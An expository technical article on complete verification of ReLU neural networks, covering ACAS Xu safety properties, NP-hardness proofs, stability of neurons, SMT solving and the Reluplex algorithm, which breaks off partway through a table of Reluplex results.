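# Complete verification of neural networks with SMT, MILP and branch-and-bound

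## The question a complete verifier answers

A complete verifier is a program that either proves that a trained neural network meets a stated condition for every input in a given region or returns an input from that region for which the condition fails. The approach comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct rather than only testing them. Its usual targets are networks whose mistakes could do harm, such as aircraft controllers and classifiers that recognise road signs.

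ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, provides an example of such a question. Its developers built a prototype in which 45 small neural networks produce the advice. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to an intruding aircraft, its bearing, its heading and the two speeds) and scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten properties that these networks should have. The third is that "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. It covers every encounter in which the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the bearing is within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, the intruder's heading is at least 3.10 radians from the aircraft's own (almost exactly opposite),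 and the aircraft and the intruder fly at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second respectively.

Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the five inputs vary continuously, so no finite number of runs can rule out a bad output between tested points.

### The network and the decision problem

A feedforward network computes its output one layer at a time. Write h₀ = x for the vector of inputs. Layer k multiplies the values of the layer before it by a matrix of weights Wₖ and adds a vector of biases bₖ:

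zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ

The entries of zₖ are the layer's pre-activations. The layer applies an activation function to each entry separately. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, this function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so hₖ = ReLU(zₖ). A ReLU with a positive pre-activation is active and outputs that value unchanged, while one with a negative pre-activation is inactive and outputs zero. The last layer usually has no activation function, and its pre-activations are the output f(x). The verifier runs after training, so all weights and biases are constants.

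A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show most of what follows:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The first layer of the network f has a weight matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the last layer adds the two results, and all biases are zero. Both inputs range over [−1, 1], and the property is that f stays below 2.5. The maximum of f on this square is 2, so the property holds. A verifier has to establish this without knowing the maximum in advance.

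A property (or specification) has two parts, an input region X and a condition that the output must meet for every x in X. Verifiers work on the negation:

Is there an x in X such that f(x) violates the output condition?

Such an x is a counterexample. For the small network, it would be a point in the square with f(x) ≥ 2.5. For the aircraft, it would be an encounter within the listed ranges where the score of "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four scores, which gives four linear inequalities on the output. The region X is normally a box or another set defined by linear inequalities.

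The two possible answers take their names from logic. "Sat" (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists and the property is false, while "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that none exists, which proves the property. Newcomers often confuse the two because "satisfied" sounds like good news. The field's annual competition follows the same convention. Its specification files describe the counterexample, so a tool proves the property by showing that the file's constraints have no solution (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Some papers use other labels. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) poses the problem with an unsafe output condition and has the verifier answer "No" if some input reaches it.

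### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, also settles every question with a proof or a counterexample. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it and looking at the output, but an "unsat" answer alone can't be checked as quickly.

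A complete verifier is guaranteed to answer only if it has enough time. The problem is NP-hard, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes, and every real run has a time limit, so complete verifiers sometimes return no answer. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), which used the verifier Marabou to check the local robustness of a classifier for a space application, needed a third result, "inconclusive", for timeouts and for activation functions too nonlinear to treat exactly. Ladner and colleagues give a timeout, a crash and an "unknown" the same score of zero.

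An incomplete method may answer "unknown" however long it runs. Most such methods compute a set that contains every output the network can reach from X, and possibly others. If the whole set meets the output condition, the property holds. If part of it fails, the cause may be a real violation or only outputs that the network cannot reach. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, describe the second case as a false alarm, in which the method reports a counterexample but the network behaves correctly on it. The property then remains undecided. Falsification, which searches for a counterexample by sampling or optimisation, has the opposite limitation, since it can refute a property but never prove one.

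All these definitions treat the network as a function on the real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which introduces small rounding errors. The two versions can disagree near the boundary of a property. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), a new standard for writing such questions, therefore requires whoever poses a question to state that a real-valued analysis is acceptable.

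### Three kinds of property

Local robustness is the property that researchers have studied most. It holds if a classifier's decision stays the same for all inputs within distance ε of a given input x⁰. Suppose the network assigns x⁰ to class c, and let f_j be its score for class j, with the highest score winning. If distance means the largest change in any single coordinate, the property reads:

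for every x with |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε in each coordinate i, f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0 for every rival class j ≠ c.

Each rival class contributes one linear condition on the output. For example, suppose a classifier of handwritten digits takes images of 28 × 28 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1. The input region is then a box in 784 dimensions, described by 1,568 linear inequalities, and there are nine output conditions, one for each wrong digit. The negated property is a disjunction, which holds if at least one rival scores at least as high as c. A verifier can check each rival separately. Nine unsat answers prove robustness, and a single sat answer refutes it. A common approach, used in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), is to append a linear layer that computes the differences f_c − f_j, so that the verifier only has to show that these outputs are positive.

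Local robustness requires only that a network's answer stay the same in the neighbourhood of one input, so a network that consistently misreads a 7 as a 1 can satisfy it. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a practical reason for the property's popularity. Nobody can define mathematically what makes an image a picture of a cat, so full correctness cannot be specified, but "small changes should not alter the answer" is easy to write as a formula.

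When the inputs have a physical meaning, much stronger statements are possible. The aircraft property above covers a whole operating region, without a reference input. Another of the ten, for a network that handles large vertical separations, covers every bearing, every heading and all distances up to 60,760 feet, and requires that the network never advise a strong turn. A proof of such a property is more useful than a proof about one encounter and its close neighbours. It also tends to take more computation, because a larger region lets more ReLUs change state. Albarghouthi points out that writing properties like these takes an expert in collision avoidance, who may still miss cases, and sides with those who think that specifying is harder than verifying.

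Relational properties compare the outputs for two or more inputs. The simplest is monotonicity, which requires f(x) to be at least as large as f(x′) whenever x is at least as large as x′. A model of house prices, for example, should be monotone in floor area. The fairness property in Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) requires that two applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender get the same decision. Global robustness, as Fukuda and colleagues define it, requires that a chosen output differ by at most δ between any two inputs in a region that lie within ε of each other. Both inputs are variables, whereas local robustness fixes one of them.

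The small network is monotone in x1, since raising x1 raises both pre-activations. It is not monotone in x2. The counterexample is the pair of points (0, −1) and (0, 0), since f(0, −1) = 1 but f(0, 0) = 0.

A verifier for single inputs can still handle such a question if one treats two copies of the network as a single larger network whose input is the pair (x, x′). This doubles the number of ReLUs and input dimensions. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks, which they attributed to this doubling and to the inputs ranging over a large domain instead of a small neighbourhood.

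### Activation patterns and linear programs

The question would be easy to answer without ReLUs, because every layer, and therefore the whole network, would be linear. An activation pattern labels every ReLU as active or inactive. An active ReLU outputs its pre-activation z and an inactive one outputs 0, so under a fixed pattern the network is a single linear function. The pattern also restricts the input x, since each active ReLU requires z ≥ 0 and each inactive one requires z ≤ 0. These restrictions are linear inequalities in x.

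The remaining problem is a linear program, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The points that satisfy the inequalities form a polygon in two dimensions and a polyhedron in higher dimensions. If this set is bounded and not empty, at least one of its corners is optimal. The simplex method, which dates from the 1940s, moves from corner to corner, improving the value until no neighbouring corner is better. Solvers routinely handle linear programs with many thousands of variables. They also detect when no point satisfies all the inequalities, which here means that no input in X produces the pattern.

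The small network has two ReLUs and hence four patterns:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Extra constraints on the square | f equals | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2, wherever x1 = 1 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

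The four regions cover the square and no maximum reaches 2.5, so the answer is unsat. If the property had been "f stays below 1.5", the first linear program would have returned a counterexample such as (1, 0).

This procedure is a complete verifier for ReLU networks because there are finitely many patterns, and each leads to a linear program that a solver can decide. Katz and colleagues use essentially this argument to prove their algorithm complete. Bollig proves a more general result by translating ReLU networks into linear real arithmetic, the logic of linear inequalities over the reals. That logic is decidable even when "for all" and "there exists" alternate, so an algorithm can in principle also decide whether a network's outputs cover the entire plane.

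Enumeration is impractical even for small networks. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Interval bounds and stable neurons

A verifier can skip many of those patterns because some ReLUs cannot change state over a limited input region. The fastest way to find these ReLUs is interval arithmetic, which passes a lower and an upper bound through the network in place of a single value. Adding two intervals means adding their lower ends and adding their upper ends. Multiplying an interval by a weight multiplies both ends, and a negative weight also swaps them. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends gives the output interval.

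On the square, x1 and x2 both lie in [−1, 1], so the pre-activations x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie in [−2, 2]. After the ReLUs the intervals are [0, 2], and their sum is [0, 4]. The upper bound of 4 is sound, and it would prove that f stays below 5. But it is too loose to show whether f stays below 2.5, which is true, or below 1.5, which is false.

The looseness arises in the final addition. Each pre-activation can reach 2, but the first does so only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1). Interval arithmetic does not track that both depend on the same x2. Albarghouthi gives a starker example, a network that computes x + (−x). Its output is always 0, yet for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1].

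A neuron is unstable if its pre-activation bounds include both negative and positive values. Both neurons are unstable on the square. If the bounds lie entirely on one side of zero, the neuron is stable, and a verifier can replace its ReLU with z or 0 without losing exactness. The verifier has to consider both states only for unstable neurons, so u of them leave at most 2ᵘ activation patterns. Whether a neuron counts as unstable depends on the bounds as well as the network. Bounds get looser in deeper layers, so a neuron there may count as unstable even though its state is the same for every input in the region.

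On the smaller box with x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.4, 0.4], both pre-activations lie in [0.1, 1.4], so both neurons are stable and active, and the network is the linear function (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1. Its maximum is 2, which proves the property there with a single pattern. Plain interval arithmetic still fails, since adding the two upper ends gives 2.8. The proof works only because the verifier, having established that both neurons are active, can add the two expressions before bounding them, so x2 cancels.

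## Worst-case complexity and what makes an instance hard in practice

With u unstable neurons, a verifier may face up to 2ᵘ activation patterns. No known algorithm avoids this exponential growth on every network, and there is strong reason to doubt that one exists, because the problem is NP-complete even for very simple networks. However, the worst case describes networks built to be difficult, and verifiers settle some questions about networks with 11,000 neurons in under two minutes.

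### From a logical formula to a network

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-hard problem would therefore give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

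Such a proof usually starts from 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three literals with "or". A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem asks whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues translated 3SAT into network verification in 2017, but their proof contained errors. Sälzer and Lange repaired it in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), and the version below is theirs.

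The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The literal X then has the value x, and "not X" has the value 1 − x. A small piece of network, or gadget, evaluates each clause:

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − sum of the three literals)

For the clause "not X1, or X2, or not X3", the literals add up to (1 − x1) + x2 + (1 − x3), so the gadget computes c = 1 − ReLU(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1). The clause is false only when X1 and X3 are true and X2 is false, which makes the pre-activation 1 and c = 0. For the other seven assignments, the pre-activation is zero or negative, so c = 1. If the network adds up the outputs of all m clause gadgets, the total equals m exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula.

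The proof is still incomplete because linear inequalities cannot restrict the inputs to 0 and 1 without also allowing every value in between. For example, take the formula made of all eight clauses that three variables allow, one for each choice of which variables to negate. It is unsatisfiable because every assignment violates exactly one clause. But when all three inputs are 1/2, every literal is 1/2, every sum is 3/2, and all eight gadgets output 1, so the network has a solution that corresponds to no truth assignment.

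### The flawed gadget and its repair

Katz and colleagues knew about this problem and added a second gadget to exclude such inputs. For a small constant ε, it computes

z = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

and the specification requires z to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that, within [0, 1], only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 meet this requirement. In fact every input in [0, 1] meets it, as Sälzer and Lange showed. With ε = 0.1 and x = 1/2, for example, both ReLUs output 0, so z = 0 and the input passes.

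Another early proof, by Ruan and colleagues, represented truth values by the signs of numbers and failed for a similar reason. The numbers −3 and −1 both stand for "false", but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1, which have opposite signs. Sälzer and Lange accepted the theorem and questioned only the proofs. Katz and colleagues also corrected their gadget, in a different way, in a 2021 extended version of their paper.

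The repaired gadget imposes the condition

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) = 1/2

The left side is the distance between x and 1/2, so the condition holds only for x = 0 and x = 1. Both gadgets fit into a single hidden layer. For n variables and m clauses, let every input range over [0, 1], write sⱼ for the sum of the literals in clause j, and let the network compute

y = Σᵢ [ReLU(1/2 − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ)

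The first sum is at most n/2 and reaches that value only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is never negative, and at such inputs it is zero only if every clause is true. So y can reach n/2 if and only if the formula is satisfiable. The network has 2n + m ReLUs, so writing it down takes little time, and a fast verifier for the property "y stays below n/2" would also solve 3SAT quickly. For the eight-clause formula to be satisfiable, y would have to reach 3/2. It is 1/2 at each of the eight corners and 0 at the point where all inputs are 1/2.

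### Membership in NP

Showing that the problem is in NP requires a short certificate for every "sat" answer. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate. Their argument had a gap, because a counterexample is a vector of real numbers and they did not bound how many digits it might need.

Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern instead, which takes one bit per ReLU. Fixing the pattern leaves a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. This also closes the gap, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution has one that takes only polynomially many digits to write down. A property that fails therefore fails at some input of polynomial length.

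It follows that only the ReLUs make the running time exponential. If their number has a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time, however many inputs and linear layers the network has.

A counterexample proves "sat", but proving that none exists may require dealing with every activation pattern. Deciding whether a property holds for all inputs is coNP-complete. If NP and coNP differ, as most theorists expect, some true properties have no short proof.

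### Restricting the network

The construction above shows that verification is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and with a specification that only bounds each input and the output separately. Sälzer and Lange prove that it is still NP-hard when every weight and bias is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for two layers and one output on every input region that contains an open set, however small.

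Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) show in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification remains NP-complete for deep networks with at most four neurons in each hidden layer. Such narrow layers cannot hold a separate value for each variable of a long formula, so they encode a string of bits in the digits of a single real number, and the network simulates a computer that reads the digits one at a time. They write the number in base 4 using only the digits 1 and 3, which leaves a gap between numbers with different leading digits. The network computes a continuous function, so it needs this gap to distinguish the two digits.

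Most numbers in the input region contain invalid digits, so Bournez and colleagues face the same difficulty that arose in the early 3SAT proofs. They solve it with a fourth value that permanently flags any input on which the simulation reads an invalid digit. If such a network is applied repeatedly to its own output, with no limit on the number of steps, whether it ever reaches a given set is undecidable. With smooth activations such as tanh, whether the problem is decidable even for a single pass depends on contested hypotheses.

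### Networks with few inputs

The 3SAT construction needs an input for every variable, and networks with few inputs are easier to verify, up to a point. Each ReLU in the first hidden layer changes state along a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes cut space into at most about nᵈ pieces, far fewer than 2ⁿ when d is small. Within each piece, the next layer's pre-activations are linear in the input, so its ReLUs cut the piece up in the same way.

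Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, turn this into an algorithm that lists the pieces layer by layer, discards combinations that leave no full-dimensional region, and solves a linear program on each final piece. With ℓ layers, of which ℓ − 1 are hidden, and at most n neurons in each, the running time is about n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the input size. This is polynomial when the depth and the number of inputs, d, are fixed. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for shallow networks, with complexity polynomial in network size but exponential in input dimension.

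Froese and colleagues show that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent of n in any verification algorithm's running time must grow in proportion to d. The hypothesis is the standard assumption that solving 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. The result rules out much better running times such as 2ᵈ·n³, where d appears only in a separate factor, and it means that listing the regions is close to the best possible.

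Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains a clique, a set of vertices that are all connected to each other, with one vertex of each colour. The network has only k inputs, one per colour. Each input selects a vertex when its value falls within one of several narrow spikes, which adds at most 1 to the output. The vertices are assigned numbers such that no two pairs have the same sum, so the network can recognise an edge from the sum of two inputs and add at most 1 more for each edge. With three colours, the maximum output is 6 if the clique exists and at most 5 if it doesn't.

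When the depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input.

Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. It is already hard to tell whether the maximum is zero or positive, and any such approximation would answer that question, because it is zero exactly when the maximum is zero. So every fast bounding method, including interval arithmetic, must be arbitrarily loose on some networks unless P = NP.

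### Why most activation patterns never arise

Trained networks are not constructed to encode hard formulas, and 2ᵘ usually greatly overstates the work. Many activation patterns are geometrically impossible. With two inputs, the lines of ten ReLUs in one layer divide the plane into at most 56 regions, so at least 968 of the 1,024 patterns match no region. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Fifty hyperplanes divide five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions, so six layers give at most about 1.8 × 10³⁸. That is still too many to enumerate, but it is smaller than the number of patterns, 2³⁰⁰, by a factor of about 10⁵².

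A verifier can also rule out many patterns at once. It can fix a few ReLUs, recompute the bounds, and drop every pattern that agrees with those choices if the bounds exclude a violation. *Learning to Split* (2025) gives an example in which the verifier searches for an output of at most −0.5. Assuming that one particular neuron is inactive rules out such an output, so the verifier drops that half of the search without fixing any other neuron. If a network has 40 unstable neurons and the bounds exclude a violation after ten are fixed, that step eliminates 2³⁰ patterns, more than a billion.

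### Radius, bounds and margin

How early this happens depends on the instance, especially the size of its input region. If the input region of the small network f is a box of radius r around (0.5, 0), both pre-activations range over [0.5 − 2r, 0.5 + 2r], so both neurons are stable for r below 0.25 and unstable above it. In a network with thousands of neurons, the same transition happens gradually as ε grows.

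Loose bounds make an instance harder to verify because they increase the number of unstable neurons and fail to settle cases that tighter bounds would settle.

The third factor is the margin, the gap between the true worst output and the value at which the property fails. The maximum of f on the square is 2. Suppose a verifier uses only interval arithmetic and cuts the square into horizontal strips. On a strip of height h, the upper bound is (1 + top) + (1 − bottom), or 2 + h. Proving that f stays below 5 takes one strip, because the bound on the whole square is 4. Proving that f stays below 2.5 takes five equal strips, and proving that it stays below 2.01 takes 201. The statement "f is at most 2" is true, but no number of strips proves it. For a classifier, a small margin means that the decision boundary passes close to the region being checked.

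A large violation is usually easy to find as well, so the difficult instances tend to be those where the property barely holds or barely fails. Benchmark designers select for these instances. Ladner and colleagues report that the proposers of one image-classification benchmark removed every image for which a gradient-based attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, and every image that a fast bounding method could easily prove robust.

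### Training for stability

Training also affects how hard a network is to verify, because it determines the weights and therefore the bounds. In an early experiment, *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues made ease of verification part of the training objective. For each ReLU, they computed a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the pre-activation during training and added the penalty −tanh(1 + l·u). The penalty is close to 1 when l and u lie far on opposite sides of zero and close to −1 when they lie far on the same side, so training pushes neurons towards stability.

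"Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability" reports experiments on classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs, checked with an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming. Setting many weights to zero was enough to make some intractable verification problems tractable. Adding a stability penalty during training, which encourages each ReLU to stay active or stay inactive across all allowed perturbations of an input, made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

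This is good evidence that training can make networks easier to verify, but weaker evidence that unstable neurons cause the difficulty, because training with a penalty also changes the network's function and its margins.

### Adding unstable neurons without changing the function

Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, separate the two effects. Their tool, ReluSplitter, makes a network harder to verify but leaves its function exactly as it was. It takes a stable neuron with pre-activation z and picks a number τ strictly between the neuron's bounds. In the simplest version it then uses the identity

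z = ReLU(z − τ) − ReLU(τ − z) + τ

Two new neurons compute the two ReLUs, and a third neuron in an extra layer adds their outputs and applies the original ReLU. Both new neurons are unstable, because z − τ can have either sign. In Li and Nguyen's example, z lies between 3 and 7 and τ is 4.5, so the new pre-activations range over [−1.5, 2.5] and [−2.5, 1.5]. The number of unstable neurons in the network rises from two to four, and the upper bound on the number of activation patterns rises from 4 to 16. The network still computes the same function, and the two new neurons can never be active together. But a verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately no longer has the exact linear relation between z and the inputs until it has fixed the states of the two new neurons.

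Li and Nguyen started with 350 instances from four competition benchmarks, all solvable within one or two minutes. They made two new versions of each, both with the same extra neurons and extra layer. One version had destabilised neurons in its first ReLU layer, while the other used parameters that added no instability, so a difference between them could not come from size alone. They allowed three times the original time limit and took the median of five runs. The table gives running times on 41 instances with fully connected digit classifiers, as multiples of the original network's time.

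| Verifier | Same size, no added instability (mean) | Destabilised (mean) | Destabilised (median) | Destabilised (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1.1 | 12.6 | 1.1 | 150 |
| Marabou | 0.8 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 20 |
| NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 66 |
| nnenum | 1.6 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 55 |

Extra size added little to verification time on these networks, while extra instability made verification six to thirteen times slower on average. The median slowdowns are much smaller because many instances were trivial, and start-up took up most of their running time. Instances that were harder to begin with tended to slow down more. Time limits also hide part of the effect, because Marabou failed to finish 13 of the 41 destabilised instances. On the two benchmarks with convolutional networks, Li and Nguyen reran 55 destabilised instances that had timed out, and only seven finished within the 20 minutes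 given to each.

The effect varies between verifiers and networks, though. On the ACAS Xu networks, α,β-CROWN took no longer on average after the change, while Marabou took 2.8 times as long. On one set of convolutional networks, α,β-CROWN timed out on some networks that had been enlarged without adding instability, although it quickly solved both the original and the destabilised versions. The number of unstable neurons is therefore a useful but rough guide to difficulty, because a verifier's speed also depends on how well its bounds and search rules suit the network. The 2026 competition's benchmarks included 120 ReluSplitter instances.

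## SMT solving: from NeVer to Reluplex, Marabou and NeuralSAT

Verifying a ReLU network combines a yes-or-no choice for each ReLU with linear inequalities. Logicians already had tools for such problems, called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. An SMT solver takes a formula made of statements from a mathematical theory, such as linear inequalities over the real numbers, joined by "and", "or" and "not". It decides whether any values of the variables make the whole formula true. The first complete verifiers were SMT solvers or closely related to them.

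### DPLL(T)

Most SMT solvers follow a scheme called DPLL(T), which combines a SAT engine with a theory solver. The SAT engine treats each inequality as an opaque Boolean variable and searches for true-or-false assignments. Its search method, DPLL, dates from the early 1960s and is named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. The theory solver, the T in DPLL(T), checks whether the inequalities that the engine has assumed can all hold together.

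The engine guesses a value for one variable and derives the consequences. If all literals of a clause but one are false, the last must be true. The theory solver then checks the resulting inequalities. If they contradict each other, the engine undoes a guess and tries the other value. The search ends with "sat" when every variable has a value and the theory solver finds a solution, and with "unsat" when a contradiction remains and no guess is left to undo.

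The engine can check whether the small network f reaches 2.5 on the square by making assumptions about which of its two ReLUs, with outputs h1 and h2, are active. If it first assumes that the first ReLU is inactive, then h1 = 0 and h2 is at most 2, so f cannot reach 2.5. The first ReLU must therefore be active, and the engine has established this without assuming anything about the state of the second. Assuming that the second is inactive fails for the same reason. With both active, f = 2·x1, which is at most 2, so the engine returns unsat after three checks. Enumerating the patterns took four linear programs.

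When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, modern engines also add a clause that forbids this combination in the rest of the search. This technique, conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), made SAT solvers practical for large industrial problems, but it was slow to reach neural network verifiers.

### Verifiers before Reluplex

Pulina and Tacchella's NeVer (2010) checked networks with sigmoid activations, smooth S-shaped curves. It replaced each curve with straight pieces and passed the result to an existing SMT solver. Whenever the solver returned a false alarm, NeVer refined the approximation and tried again. According to Katz and colleagues, it could handle networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. In 2015 Scheibler and colleagues applied an SMT solver to a neural controller that balances a pole on a cart.

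Huang and colleagues (2017) studied the local robustness of image classifiers. Their method replaces the infinite neighbourhood of an image with a finite set of points and propagates this set through the network layer by layer. It works for any activation function, but Katz and colleagues object that an unsat answer holds only if the chosen points represent all the other points in the neighbourhood.

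An ordinary SMT solver can represent a ReLU with pre-activation z and output h exactly as a disjunction: either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. In the worst case, the SAT engine must check every activation pattern. Katz and colleagues found that this also happens in practice, which limits the approach to very small networks.

Two verifiers published in 2017, Ehlers's Planet and Reluplex, therefore moved the ReLUs from the SAT engine into the theory solver, which splits on a ReLU only when it has to. Planet also introduced a relaxation that is still in use. If the bounds on z are l < 0 and u > 0, it replaces the ReLU with three inequalities:

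h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Together they confine the point (z, h) to a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. In the small network both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2], so each output is at most (z + 2)/2. Adding the two gives f ≤ x1 + 2, so f ≤ 3. This is tighter than the interval bound of 4 but doesn't prove that f stays below 2.5.

### How Reluplex works

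Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", extends the simplex method. Simplex lets variables temporarily violate their bounds while it looks for a solution, and Reluplex also lets them temporarily violate the ReLU constraints.

Each ReLU becomes a pair of variables, z and h. Linear equations connect z to the previous layer and h to the next layer. Each equation gets an auxiliary variable that measures the difference between its two sides and whose lower and upper bounds are both zero. Every variable has a current value, initially 0.

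Reluplex stores the equations in a table called the tableau, which expresses some variables (the basic ones) in terms of the others. Reluplex can change a non-basic variable directly, in a step called an update, which also changes the basic variables that depend on it. To change a basic variable, Reluplex first swaps it with a non-basic variable from its equation. This swap, called a pivot, rearranges the equations without changing their solutions. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no non-basic variable can move in a direction that would help, the current branch has no solution.

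These steps are ordinary simplex. Reluplex adds rules that apply once every variable is within its bounds but some pair has h ≠ max(0, z). It repairs such a pair by setting h to max(0, z) or z to h, after a pivot if necessary. The repair may push other variables out of bounds, which simplex then corrects. If all bounds and ReLU constraints hold at the same time, the current input values are a counterexample.

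Repairs can undo one another indefinitely, so Reluplex counts the repairs to each pair. After five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, it splits the search into one branch with z ≥ 0 and another with z ≤ 0. The search terminates because there are only finitely many ReLUs to split on.

Reluplex also reduces the number of splits by tightening bounds. Each row of the tableau implies bounds on its basic variable, which Reluplex computes by interval arithmetic from the bounds of the other variables in the row. If the new bounds make a ReLU stable, it needs no split. Katz and colleagues often saw that after Reluplex had split on about 10 percent of the ReLUs, tighter bounds made all the others stable.

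Tightening can also push a variable's lower bound above its upper bound, which is a contradiction. Reluplex then identifies which split caused it. If Reluplex is eight splits deep and the contradiction already follows from the first five, it can undo the last three at once, without trying their other branches. This is called back-jumping, and it is a simple form of the conflict analysis that SAT solvers use.

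### A query solved without a split

Katz and colleagues illustrate the rules on a network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y. Its pre-activations are z1 = x and z2 = −x, and y = h1 + h2, so y equals x for every x in [0, 1]. The query asks whether an input in [0, 1] can produce an output in [0.5, 1]. The three auxiliary variables, which must all be zero, are

a1 = z1 − x, a2 = z2 + x, a3 = y − h1 − h2

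| Step | x | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Update y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a3 = 0.5 |
| Pivot a3 with h1, set a3 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | h1 ≠ max(0, z1) |
| Repair the pair by setting z1 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a1 = 0.5 |
| Pivot a1 with x, set a1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a2 = 0.5 |
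| Pivot a2 with z2, set a2 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The answer is sat, with x = 0.5. One repair was enough, and Reluplex never had to decide in advance which ReLU was active.

### Results on the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, each to check whether some output can reach a given value. With a time limit of four hours, Reluplex solved all eight in 2 to 93 seconds each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the others. Its logs showed that the three it solved were the ones where it could avoid case splits. The SMT solvers Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Z3 and CVC4 solved none. All eight queries were satisfiable, so the comparison did not test how well the solvers could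 prove that no solution exists.

The ten safety properties were a harder test, and most of them required proofs.

| Property | Result | Hours | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 networks proved, 4 timeouts | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 1 proved | 0.1 | 88,388 |
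| | 35 violated | 22.9 | 284,515 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and closing: never "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5. Near intruder from the left: "strong right" | 1 proved | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 50.1 | 548,496 |
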